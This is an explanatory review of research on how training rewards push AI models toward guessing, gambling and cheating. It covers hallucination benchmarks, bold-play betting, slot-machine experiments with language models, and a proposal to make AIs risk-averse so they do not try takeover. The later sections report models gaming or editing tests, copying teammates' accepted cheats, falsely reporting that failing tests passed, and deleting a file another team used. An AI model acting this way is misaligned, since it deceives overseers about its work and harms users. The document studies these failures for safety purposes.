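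Chen and Li prove that, on average, training encourages a model to abstain on a problem exactly when the share of its answers that are right is below *λ*/(1 + *λ*). The same threshold is sound for deciding when a finished model should abstain, because its chance of being right won't change. But a model in training is supposed to improve, and under an outcome reward it improves by producing answers that turn out to be right.

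They describe the process with two equations. If *a* is the share of attempts that produce an answer and *q* is the share of those answers that are right, then

d*a*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *a*)((1 + *λ*)*q* − *λ*)

d*q*/d*t* = *κ*(1 + *λ*)*aq*(1 − *q*),

where *κ* sets how quickly skill grows compared with the tendency to answer. In the first equation, the model answers less and less often whenever *q* is below the threshold. In the second, skill always grows, but more slowly when there are fewer answers to learn from. Skill has to reach the threshold before the answers dry up.

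With a penalty of 1 and *κ* of 0.5, a model whose answers are initially right 20% of the time must start by answering more than 36% of the time to reach full skill. If it starts by answering half the time, its skill passes the 50% threshold and it goes on to answer everything correctly. If it starts by answering a quarter of the time, it eventually stops answering, with its skill stuck at about 31%. With no penalty, the first equation is never negative, and the model reaches full skill from any starting point above zero. Real training is far messier, and Chen and Li offer the equations only to explain a mechanism.

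Chen and Li trained Qwen3-8B for 50 updates on 400 mathematics problems, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt. When the model used up its reasoning allowance, the software stopped the reasoning and prompted it to answer. The table gives results on 500 test problems from DAPO, the collection that also supplied the training problems. The last column is right answers minus wrong ones after a filtering step that they applied to every trained version.

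| Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Ran out of tokens | Net score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6% | 10.6% | – | – |
| No penalty | 41.4% | 18.9% | 36.1% | 26.8 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 46.2% | 21.8 |
| Penalty of 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 58.2% | 19.6 |
| Penalty of 1, option to abstain | 33.4% | 18.2% | 44.8% | 21.2 |

Training with a penalty of 1 barely changed the model's results. Training without a penalty raised right answers by 13 points and wrong answers by 8. Even before filtering, the model trained without a penalty had the higher net score when wrong answers were scored with a penalty of 1, at 22.5 compared with 19.2 for the model trained with that penalty. The order reversed on Omni-MATH, a harder collection that the models hadn't trained on, where the unfiltered net scores were −1.0 for the model trained without a penalty and 5.3 for the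 model trained with one. A user who accepted every answer there would have been better off with the penalised model.

Chen and Li use the filtering step to bring back abstention. They freeze the trained model and score each answer by how improbable its least likely 10% of tokens were on average. They then run the model on a few hundred problems with known answers and choose a cutoff that lets through no more than a set number of wrong answers. For example, to keep wrong submissions to 6.5% of all problems, they allow at most 18 among 300. If future problems resemble those 300, the expected rate of wrong submissions is at most 6.3%.

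Filtering cut wrong answers on Omni-MATH from 30.3% to 5.8% of problems, but it also cut right answers from 29.3% to 16.7%. The resulting net score was 10.8, compared with 8.3 for the penalised model after the same filtering. Changing the risk target later requires only a new cutoff. But the guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all problems, not as a share of the answers a user sees. About a quarter of the Omni-MATH answers that passed the filter were still wrong. At a penalty of 3, submitting those that passed would score slightly worse than submitting nothing.

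This is a serious objection to penalising errors early, but it doesn't show that penalties always backfire. Chen and Li trained each penalised version only once, on mathematics alone, and gave running out of tokens the same reward as abstaining. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, running out of tokens cost half as much as a wrong answer, so the model couldn't escape a penalty that way. Their mathematics model also got 88.6% of problems right without a penalty, well above the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1, so most of its answers were worth giving. The collapse at a penalty of 20 is what we would expect from Chen and Li's argument, because the threshold there is 95% and the model averages 84% without a penalty.

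Average accuracy can hide the problem, though. Before training, Qwen3-8B was right on 73% of the DAPO problems it answered, which is also above 50%. The damage comes from individual problems that the model usually gets wrong, which are already hard to teach with GRPO. A developer could train without a penalty until the model stops improving and then add one. Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics runs did begin with 20 steps without a penalty, but only to teach the answer format, so neither study tests how long such a stage should last.

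### How often commercial models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing in commercial models with a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

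The benchmark also has a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and so applies a penalty of 1. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was third with 46, although Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. These figures imply roughly the following results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
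| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

When Claude Fable 5.1 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Which model is better depends on the user's *λ*. Claude Fable 5.1 is better if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better otherwise. People still pay attention to accuracy by itself, which gives no credit for abstaining. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists second place in AA-Omniscience accuracy among the strengths of GPT-6.2 Astra.

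The results can't show that Google penalised wrong answers in training and Anthropic didn't, because the two products differ in their training text, size, human feedback and settings, and possibly in reward. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the developers of leading reasoning models don't document their reward functions. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have different rates even though they come from the same company.

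The hallucination rate also covers a different set of questions for each model, because it leaves out those the model got right. A model that knows more is therefore scored on more obscure questions, where it may be harder to recognise ignorance. A low rate also does not show that a model knows much. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

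## Betting to reach a target

A model that loses nothing by giving a wrong answer should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Similarly, a gambler who must reach a fixed sum does no better by falling just short than by losing everything, so betting can be rational even at bad odds.

### Bold play

Suppose a gambler has 10 units of money and needs 20 by morning to repay a debt. The only bet available is red on an American roulette wheel, which pays even money and has an 18/38 chance of winning. On average, each bet loses 2/38 of the stake, or about 5.3%. Someone who wanted as much money as possible on average would refuse to play, but this gambler has to play to have any chance of repaying the debt.

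Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, explains two opposite strategies, based on a classic book by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. In timid play, the gambler bets one unit at a time. In bold play, the gambler bets everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. If *p* is the chance of winning a bet and *q* the chance of losing it, a timid gambler who starts with *x* units reaches a target of *a* with probability

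((*q*/*p*)^*x* − 1)/((*q*/*p*)^*a* − 1).

Here *q*/*p* is 10/9. The table gives the chance of reaching 20 units from three starting points.

| Starting money | Bold play | Timid play |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | 47% | 26% |
| 15 | 72% | 53% |

Bold play works better because it gives the casino less to take a cut of. Starting from 10 units, the timid gambler makes about 92 bets on average and so stakes about 92 units, while the bold gambler stakes 10 once. Either gambler finishes with 0 or 20, so the chance of success is the average final amount divided by 20:

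(10 − 0.0526*S*)/20,

where *S* is the average total staked. This gives 47% when *S* is 10 and 26% when it is 92.

Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target in a game like this than bold play. This result can fail if the casino limits the size of bets. According to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, bold play is not necessarily best when, for example, the largest allowed bet is between a quarter and a third of the target. Bold play is also the wrong strategy when the odds favour the gambler. With a 20/38 chance of winning each bet, timid play turns 10 units into 20 about 74% of the time, while betting all 10 at once succeeds only about 53% of the time.

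A success-only reward can set the same kind of target for an AI agent. Suppose a developer trains a trading agent with a reward of 1 if it doubles the money in an account and 0 otherwise. If every available trade loses money on average, training favours one huge trade over many small ones, and either over leaving the money alone, which the account's owner would prefer. Unlike a contingent-fee lawyer, the agent loses nothing when a long shot fails. Rewarding it for the final balance instead would remove its reason to gamble.

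### Copying lucky attempts

Some training methods can teach a model to gamble even when the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies methods that train a model on a fixed collection of past attempts. The model learns to predict the next action from the current situation and the total reward, or return, that the attempt went on to earn. When someone then asks for a high return, the model takes the action it associates with that return.

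Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 2 one time in ten and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble averages

0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.8.

If the collection contains 500 attempts of each kind, about 50 attempts earned 2, and all of those were gambles. A model asked for a return of 2 therefore gambles every time. More data doesn't help, because the attempts that lost 10 are never among those that earned 2.

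Asking a model for a modest return is safe in this example but not in general. Paster and colleagues give another example, in which three actions are equally common in the data. One always returns 1, and another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the attempts that returned 1 used the risky action, so a model asked for 1 also chooses it a third of the time and averages −0.17.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if reaching it in past attempts did not depend on how chance events turned out. Their method, ESPER, groups attempts by the agent's actions, ignoring the luck that followed, and labels each attempt with its group's average return. In the first example, every gamble is labeled −8.8 and every safe action is labeled 1, so a model asked for the highest available return chooses the safe action.

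ESPER was tested on a gambling task, the board game Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048. The best possible average score on each was 1. CQL is an established method that estimates the value of each action.

| Task | Asking for a high return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

GRPO avoids this fault because it learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. If the reward were the actual payoff, it would learn to avoid the gamble that averages −8.8. But if the reward were 1 for reaching the target of 2 and 0 otherwise, GRPO would learn to gamble too, since the safe action would never succeed. Pass@k training is designed to reward a rare win among several attempts, which is fine for a mathematics problem but not when each failure loses 10.

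GRPO can still make a model overconfident about chance events when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Suppose a model forecasts an event with a true probability of 70%, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the model currently says 90%, saying 91% would gain about 0.01 when the event happens and lose about 0.1 when it doesn't. The change loses reward on average, so training should lower the forecast. But every attempt in a group faces the same outcome, and the division makes the small gains count about as much as the large losses. Because the gains come 70% of the time, the forecast keeps rising.

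*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained with this version of GRPO became highly overconfident about yes-or-no events, while two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated forecasts from the same kind of reward. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents without the division, adds that the distortion can also spread probability too evenly or shift it from one outcome to another.

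### Language models at a slot machine

A prompt can also give a model a target, without changing its training. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models that are now old or small, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The betting experiments varied the instructions and rules given to models that were already trained, so they don't show the effects of rewards during training. The researchers use "addiction-like" to mean betting patterns that match clinical signs of problem gambling, such as chasing losses, and don't claim that the models feel cravings.

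In the first game, each model started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time. The machine kept 10% of each bet on average, and the model could stop at any point. When every bet was fixed at $10, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of its games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

Larger bets could explain that difference, so the researchers also compared the two rules with the same maximum bet. Under one rule, the model bet the maximum every round, and under the other it chose any amount up to the maximum. Averaged over three models, letting the model choose raised the bankruptcy rate at all four maximums, by 7 to 45 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini usually bet only $15 to $20 even when it could bet $70, but it played for 17 to 20 rounds, so its expected losses added up over many bets, as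 they do for the timid gambler at roulette.

Another experiment gave LLaMA-3.1-8B a little more freedom at each step:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game sets every bet at $70 | 2% |
| The model chooses one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model chooses again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model chooses again each round, up to $100 | 80% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from being able to change the bet after a loss. But part of the gap exists simply because the models often don't bet at all when the bet size is fixed, and so can't go bankrupt. In a similar comparison, LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-bet games, and Gemma-2-9B in only 21.

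The second game offered a safe exit and three investments that lost money on average but carried different amounts of risk. Some prompts told the model to set its own profit goal, some told it to maximise its reward, and some did both or neither. Setting a goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while the instruction to maximise reward made almost no difference. Models with goals also chose the riskiest investment more often, although it had the same expected loss as the least risky one.

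A player with a fixed target and bad odds has good reason to prefer the riskiest investment, as bold play shows. But the models raised their targets during play in almost half of the games with a goal prompt, compared with 11% to 17% of other games. Bold play gives a good chance of reaching a target only if the player stops there. Someone who keeps raising the target in a losing game will eventually go bankrupt, so the models' behaviour wasn't simply a clever response to a goal.

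Giving models a clearer instruction, to maximise expected value, reduced the gap between fixed and free betting in every model that had one. In this slot machine, maximising expected value means not playing. The researchers also changed how the two open models bet by altering their internal activity. They measured the difference in each model's activity between rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with unusually cautious ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity during play raised its bets, and removing the same component lowered them.

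### When losing ends the game

An agent may take different risks if running out of money, time or a user's patience ends its run. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent with a budget *b* that rises and falls with its rewards. The run ends when the budget reaches zero. The value of an action is

E[max(−*b*, *R*)] + *F*,

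where *R* is the immediate reward, E means the average and *F* is the average future reward, counting only the cases in which the agent survives. The first term encourages risk because the agent can't lose more than *b*. The second encourages caution because an agent that runs out of budget earns nothing more.

Suppose an AI assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. The budget is currently 10, and the user leaves if it reaches zero. The assistant has one response left and can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one.

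| Response | Possible rewards | Average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for a user who bears the full loss, but an assistant with capped losses prefers the very detailed one. With a larger budget, the cap matters less and the assistant gives the moderate answer. If the budget is small but the conversation may last long, survival matters more and the assistant asks for more detail. In this example, the assistant stops choosing the riskiest answer between 100 and 200 remaining rounds.

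The effect of time is easier to calculate in a coin game. The player starts with $1 and in each round can either take a certain $1 or bet on an even chance of winning or losing $10. With three rounds left, betting first gives an average final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for playing safe first. With ten rounds left, playing safe first gives $11 on average and betting first gives $10.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues described this game to five language models. All five played safe with ten rounds left. With three rounds left, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) took the risk when the prompt encouraged long reasoning, but not when it told them to think as little as possible. The two models without extended reasoning played safe in both games. The researchers offer this as an illustration rather than a statistical test, but it suggests that better reasoning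 can make a model more willing to exploit capped losses, at least when the prompt tells it to maximise expected returns.

In the survival model, larger penalties may not stop a reckless action. Changing the worst result from −100 to −1,000 leaves the assistant's capped average at 9, because its budget is still only 10. Raising the reward for asking from 1 to more than 9 would stop it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that such bonuses can prevent a bad outcome if some safe action shares no possible outcomes with the actions that risk it. If the safe and risky actions share outcomes, a bonus can make both more attractive.

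This argument against penalties depends on the cap, because a developer who can subtract points after the run ends can still make the very detailed answer unattractive. A success-only reward has a cap, since no failure can score below 0. The model also assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly, so it is better evidence about what rewards encourage than about what real agents will do.

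### Training models to avoid risk

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. They warn that this caution may also keep models from taking worthwhile risks.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends making AI systems risk-averse in case their goals differ from what their developers intended. A system with unintended goals might try to escape human control because its developers would otherwise change it or shut it down. Like the gambler with a debt, it would have little to lose by trying. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AI systems for their work so that they have something to lose.

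If an AI system cared only about the average amount of resources it obtained, an even chance of taking over the universe would be worth half the universe. Nobody could afford to pay it that much to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want each additional dollar to matter less to the system than the one before. Their main example gives wealth *w* a value of

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

However large *w* becomes, *u* never exceeds 1. If a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the system with nothing when it fails, its value is at most 0.5. Suppose the system thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay *x*. It prefers cooperation if

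0.51(1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5,

which a promise of $394 satisfies. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is about 10 cents a day. At 90% trust, $82 would be enough. But if the system thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay, no amount will work, because promising more money can't raise *u* above 1.

Too much risk aversion would cause different problems. An extremely risk-averse system might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of working for a 51% chance of $394. But the level of risk aversion doesn't have to be exact. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one in the example would have to be offered about $3.94 million, which Forethought argues could still be affordable if its work were valuable enough.

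This proposal is about a system's attitude to money and other resources, not to the reward used in training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) studies risk aversion about reward, in which training gives more weight to the attempts with the lowest rewards. That wouldn't help with a success-only reward. The cautious plan from earlier succeeds 60% of the time, while the reckless plan succeeds 65% of the time but destroys data when it fails. If training used only the worst half of each plan's attempts, the average reward would be 0.2 for the cautious plan and 0.3 for the reckless one, so training would still favour the reckless plan.

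### Results and objections

Developers can't safely let a model practise real attempts at seizing power, so caution learned from small bets would have to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by training models on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100. Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 2% of questions with astronomically large prizes before training, and in about 70% after training on worked examples. It still chose the risky option almost a third of the time, which is too often for a safeguard against rebellion.

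Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained models to behave like a risk-averse character. They gave one copy of the model, the teacher, descriptions such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A second copy, without the descriptions, learned to match the teacher's responses to 960 open-ended situations. These did not include the multiple-choice gambles that the researchers later used as a test.

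The method worked well on two Gemma models, which came close to their teachers on the original test, and less well on two Qwen models. The order changed when the researchers altered the format, for example by having the model act through a software tool. On the altered questions that tested for excessive risk-taking, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. The 90% and 95% figures are for the best of 12 descriptions, so a typical description would probably do worse. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

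Character training also had side effects. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion, and all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards over larger later ones. Zhang and colleagues and Dhoot and colleagues both tested hypothetical choices, so neither study shows that a system with harmful goals would accept a real payment and cooperate.

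In a LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter argued that humanity might learn more from a failed takeover than from a deal. A clumsy attempt by a less cautious AI could persuade governments to act, whereas a cautious AI might wait until it was more likely to succeed. The reply was that an AI willing to try might succeed, and that people might dismiss the evidence from a failed attempt anyway. The commenter also worried that caution might lead an AI to avoid deals altogether.

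Another objection is that payment can buy only work that someone can judge. That would be a serious limitation in safety research, where a plausible but wrong answer could be hard to detect. Supporters of the proposal suggest paying bonuses later, once people know how well the work turned out. This would work only if the system trusted people to pay and no mistake made later payment impossible.

Cooperation may also be risky for the AI. Its developers could stop paying it by mistake or because their policy changed, or another AI could take over first. A supporter replied that a system with the example preferences cares mainly about its next $400. At $10 a day it would earn that in 40 days, so distant dangers would give it little reason to rebel. This reply doesn't apply to a system that expects to lose its pay within those 40 days.

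## Cheating on tasks that are too hard

An agent that is unlikely to reach a target can cheat as well as gamble. A contingent-fee lawyer can turn down a hopeless case, but a model in training has to attempt every task it gets. If an honest failure earns nothing, fooling the verifier may be the only way to earn a reward, so we would expect more reward hacking on harder tasks. Agents do often cheat more as tasks get harder, but how much they cheat also depends on the kind of task and the model. It is less clear how much of this behaviour comes from the training reward.

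### When cheating earns more than honest work

Suppose honest work succeeds with probability *p*, and a cheat gets past the verifier with probability *h*. If passing earns 1 and everything else earns 0, cheating has the higher expected reward whenever

*h* > *p*.

A cheat that works 30% of the time is a bad choice on a task the agent can solve 60% of the time, but a good choice on one it can solve 5% of the time.

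GRPO also reinforces a successful cheat more strongly on a hard task than on an easier one. If one of eight attempts passes by cheating and the other seven fail, the average reward is 0.125 and the cheat has an advantage of 0.875. On an easier task, six of the other seven attempts might succeed honestly. The average is then 0.875, and the cheat's advantage is only 0.125. A model often learns nothing from hard problems because every attempt fails, but a single successful cheat gives GRPO something to reinforce.

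The prediction depends on *h* as well as *p*. If a task is both hard to solve and hard to cheat on, there is little to gain from trying.

### Harder games

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted ways to cheat in text-based games so that software could detect automatically when an agent used them. In their main experiment, an agent could look up the solution in a file or exploit a bug in the game. They made each of three games harder in five steps:

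| Game | What changed | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the tiles | 5 | 50 |

Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 Codex, played each version ten times. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most combinations of model and game. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model cheats on any one version, but the pattern is more convincing because it appeared across different games and models.

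In a separate Wordle experiment, the researchers made cheating harder by hiding the solution more thoroughly, and the models cheated less. Two of them cheated every time when the prompt told them where the solution was, and never when they had to look for it. Both experiments fit the comparison between *h* and *p*.

Some of the cheating may have been innocent, since the benchmark counts opening the solution file as cheating and an agent might open it out of curiosity. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating in all five models but did not eliminate it. Promising rewards for winning and punishment for losing made little difference, as did telling models they would be replaced if they lost. Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less under this pressure. The models therefore responded much more to the game's difficulty than to a description of what they stood to gain, which is consistent with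 the weak effects of promising models money.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar pattern on 20 programming tasks from large software projects. Nearly every model searched for an existing fix instead of working one out, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Most of these searches happened on the hardest tasks, and they were rare on the easier ones. Gui had removed the answers and blocked internet access, so the searches could not succeed, but the models may not have known that.

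### Impossible programming tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions, for example by requiring a function to return 5 when the correct answer was 4. They told models to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

When the tests contained one wrong value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but on 2.9% of short programming problems. Honest success was impossible in both cases, so something else must explain the gap. For instance, the agents working on the software projects had more tools, which may have given them more ways to cheat.

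The prompt's wording also had a large effect. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts, one of which asked it to pass all the tests. It cheated only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed tests. Under the looser prompts, GPT-5 may have cheated in some cases because it guessed wrong about what the user wanted.

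Zhong and colleagues normally let agents submit up to ten times and told them after each failure which tests they had failed. In another version, agents could flag the task for a person and stop. On software projects with contradictory tests, this option cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. For the two OpenAI models, at least, much of the cheating seems to have depended on the agents having no acceptable way to give up.

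Models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy, which seems to contradict the prediction. But *p* was zero for all the impossible tasks, so their original difficulty could affect only how much an agent had to understand before it could cheat, not its chance of honest success. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a cheater may need more time to understand a complicated project. Their result is evidence against the rule that harder tasks always produce more cheating, but not against the comparison between *h* and *p*.

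### After a teammate's cheat is accepted

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents an honest alternative to cheating from the start. The problems came from ImpossibleBench, and most had one wrong value in the tests. The instructions forbade agents to modify the tests or write code that treated the test inputs as special cases. An agent that could not complete the task as specified was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. It could also submit correct code and fail the tests.

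Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. An impossible task is therefore not enough to make most agents cheat, at least when the instructions forbid cheating and offer an alternative.

Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

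After seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid suggests that the acceptance acted as permission and that the teammate's code supplied a method. An accepted cheat is also good evidence that cheating works, so an agent trying to pass would have reason to raise its estimate of *h*.

But expected reward can't be the whole explanation. When agents read an extra line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw the rejected code cheated anyway.

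Another of Vaid's comparisons tests the effect of difficulty more directly. Agents saw either an empty record or the work of six honest teammates who had all failed. None of the agents with an empty record cheated, but 14% of those with failing teammates did. Apparently, seeing honest work fail can encourage agents to cheat even when they have no cheat to copy.

Seeing a cheat accepted also made agents more likely to cheat on a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen this went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid never retrained the models, so most of the effect disappeared when the conversation ended.

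### A signal that the task is going badly

A model's internal activity can indicate that a task is going badly before the model cheats. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three open models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers took the difference between each model's average activity on the two kinds of story and called it "task badness". This signal grew when they told a model that its fix had failed more times, but not when they changed another number in the same sentence.

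The clearest results came from Qwen3.6-27B on impossible programming tasks. In runs where the model cheated, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of its overall activity during the ten turns before the first cheat. In honest runs, the signal rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After a cheat, it eventually fell to 0.8%. However, 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated, so no particular level made cheating inevitable.

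The researchers then subtracted the signal from the model's activity while it worked. On one task, a moderate subtraction reduced cheating from 97% to 39%. The model still recognised that the tests were contradictory, but it tried honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much eliminated cheating, but for a worse reason: in 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly said that failing tests had passed.

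This is good evidence that the signal can affect cheating in Qwen, though it probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs naturally. The moderate subtraction was about ten times as large as the natural rise before a cheat. Subtracting an unrelated signal for nostalgia also reduced cheating, to 83%, so some of the effect may not be specific to failure.

Results were mixed in the other two models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Subtracting it lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting it lowered cheating from 42% to 20% on an impossible programming task but had no effect on a business task whose instructions were unclear about whether the shortcut was allowed.

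### Large projects and random data

The size of a project may matter more than the difficulty of its parts. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required.

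Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, even for the largest programs. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. They attribute the growth more to the number of ways features can interact, which increases much faster than the number of visible tests, than to the difficulty of individual features. In a large project, an agent can therefore pass the visible tests while leaving more of the real work undone, which means *h* is higher.

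However, a gap doesn't prove that an agent cheated. One agent clearly did, by submitting a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that built every feature in good faith and made mistakes when combining them would also count as reward hacking under this measure. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for weaker models. That fits the prediction, since the same project is harder for a weaker model, but weaker models would also make more honest mistakes. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

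Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, report what looks like a clearer counterexample. They asked seven agents to make predictions from tables of synthetic data. Two of the tasks contained a real pattern, along with a flaw in the data that let an agent raise its public score in a way that wouldn't work on new data. In the third task, the correct labels were the results of coin flips, so no honest method could reliably beat 50%. The prediction implies that agents should cheat most on the third task, but they cheated least:

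| Task | Runs judged as cheating |
|---|---|
| Data from the same sources in training and test sets | 82.5% |
| Near-copies of test examples in the training set | 72.5% |
| Random labels | 16.3% |

The low figure partly reflects how the researchers defined cheating. Agents working with random labels often read the test answers, which the instructions forbade, but the researchers told the AI judges not to count this as cheating unless the final solution used the answers. The two judges also disagreed most on this task, putting the cheating rate at 11.7% and 21.0%. The tasks also differ in more than the chance of honest success. Looking up similar examples can look like ordinary data analysis, whereas beating chance on random labels requires fitting the test answers.

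Comparing datasets of different sizes avoids some of these problems. Across the three tasks, cheating fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data made the honest pattern easier to find, which would support the prediction. But cheating did not fall this way on the task where it was most common, perhaps because the shortcut was still easier than honest work.

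### Differences between models

Models given the same tasks cheat at very different rates. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a reward-hacking benchmark that averages each of 20 models' cheating rates across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The table shows some of the results.

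| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan describes these as ordinary tasks, so the results don't show how each model behaves as its chance of success falls. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. One example is an agent that was asked to free up storage and deleted a large file another team was still using.

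General ability doesn't explain the differences in any simple way. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models usually cheated more on impossible tasks, while SpecBench found larger gaps for weaker models. The news site The Decoder quotes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested models on cybersecurity tasks and concluded that training techniques substantially affect cheating.

Which models cheat more also depends on the experiment. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing one. But Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compared two other models and found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

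### Changing the training reward

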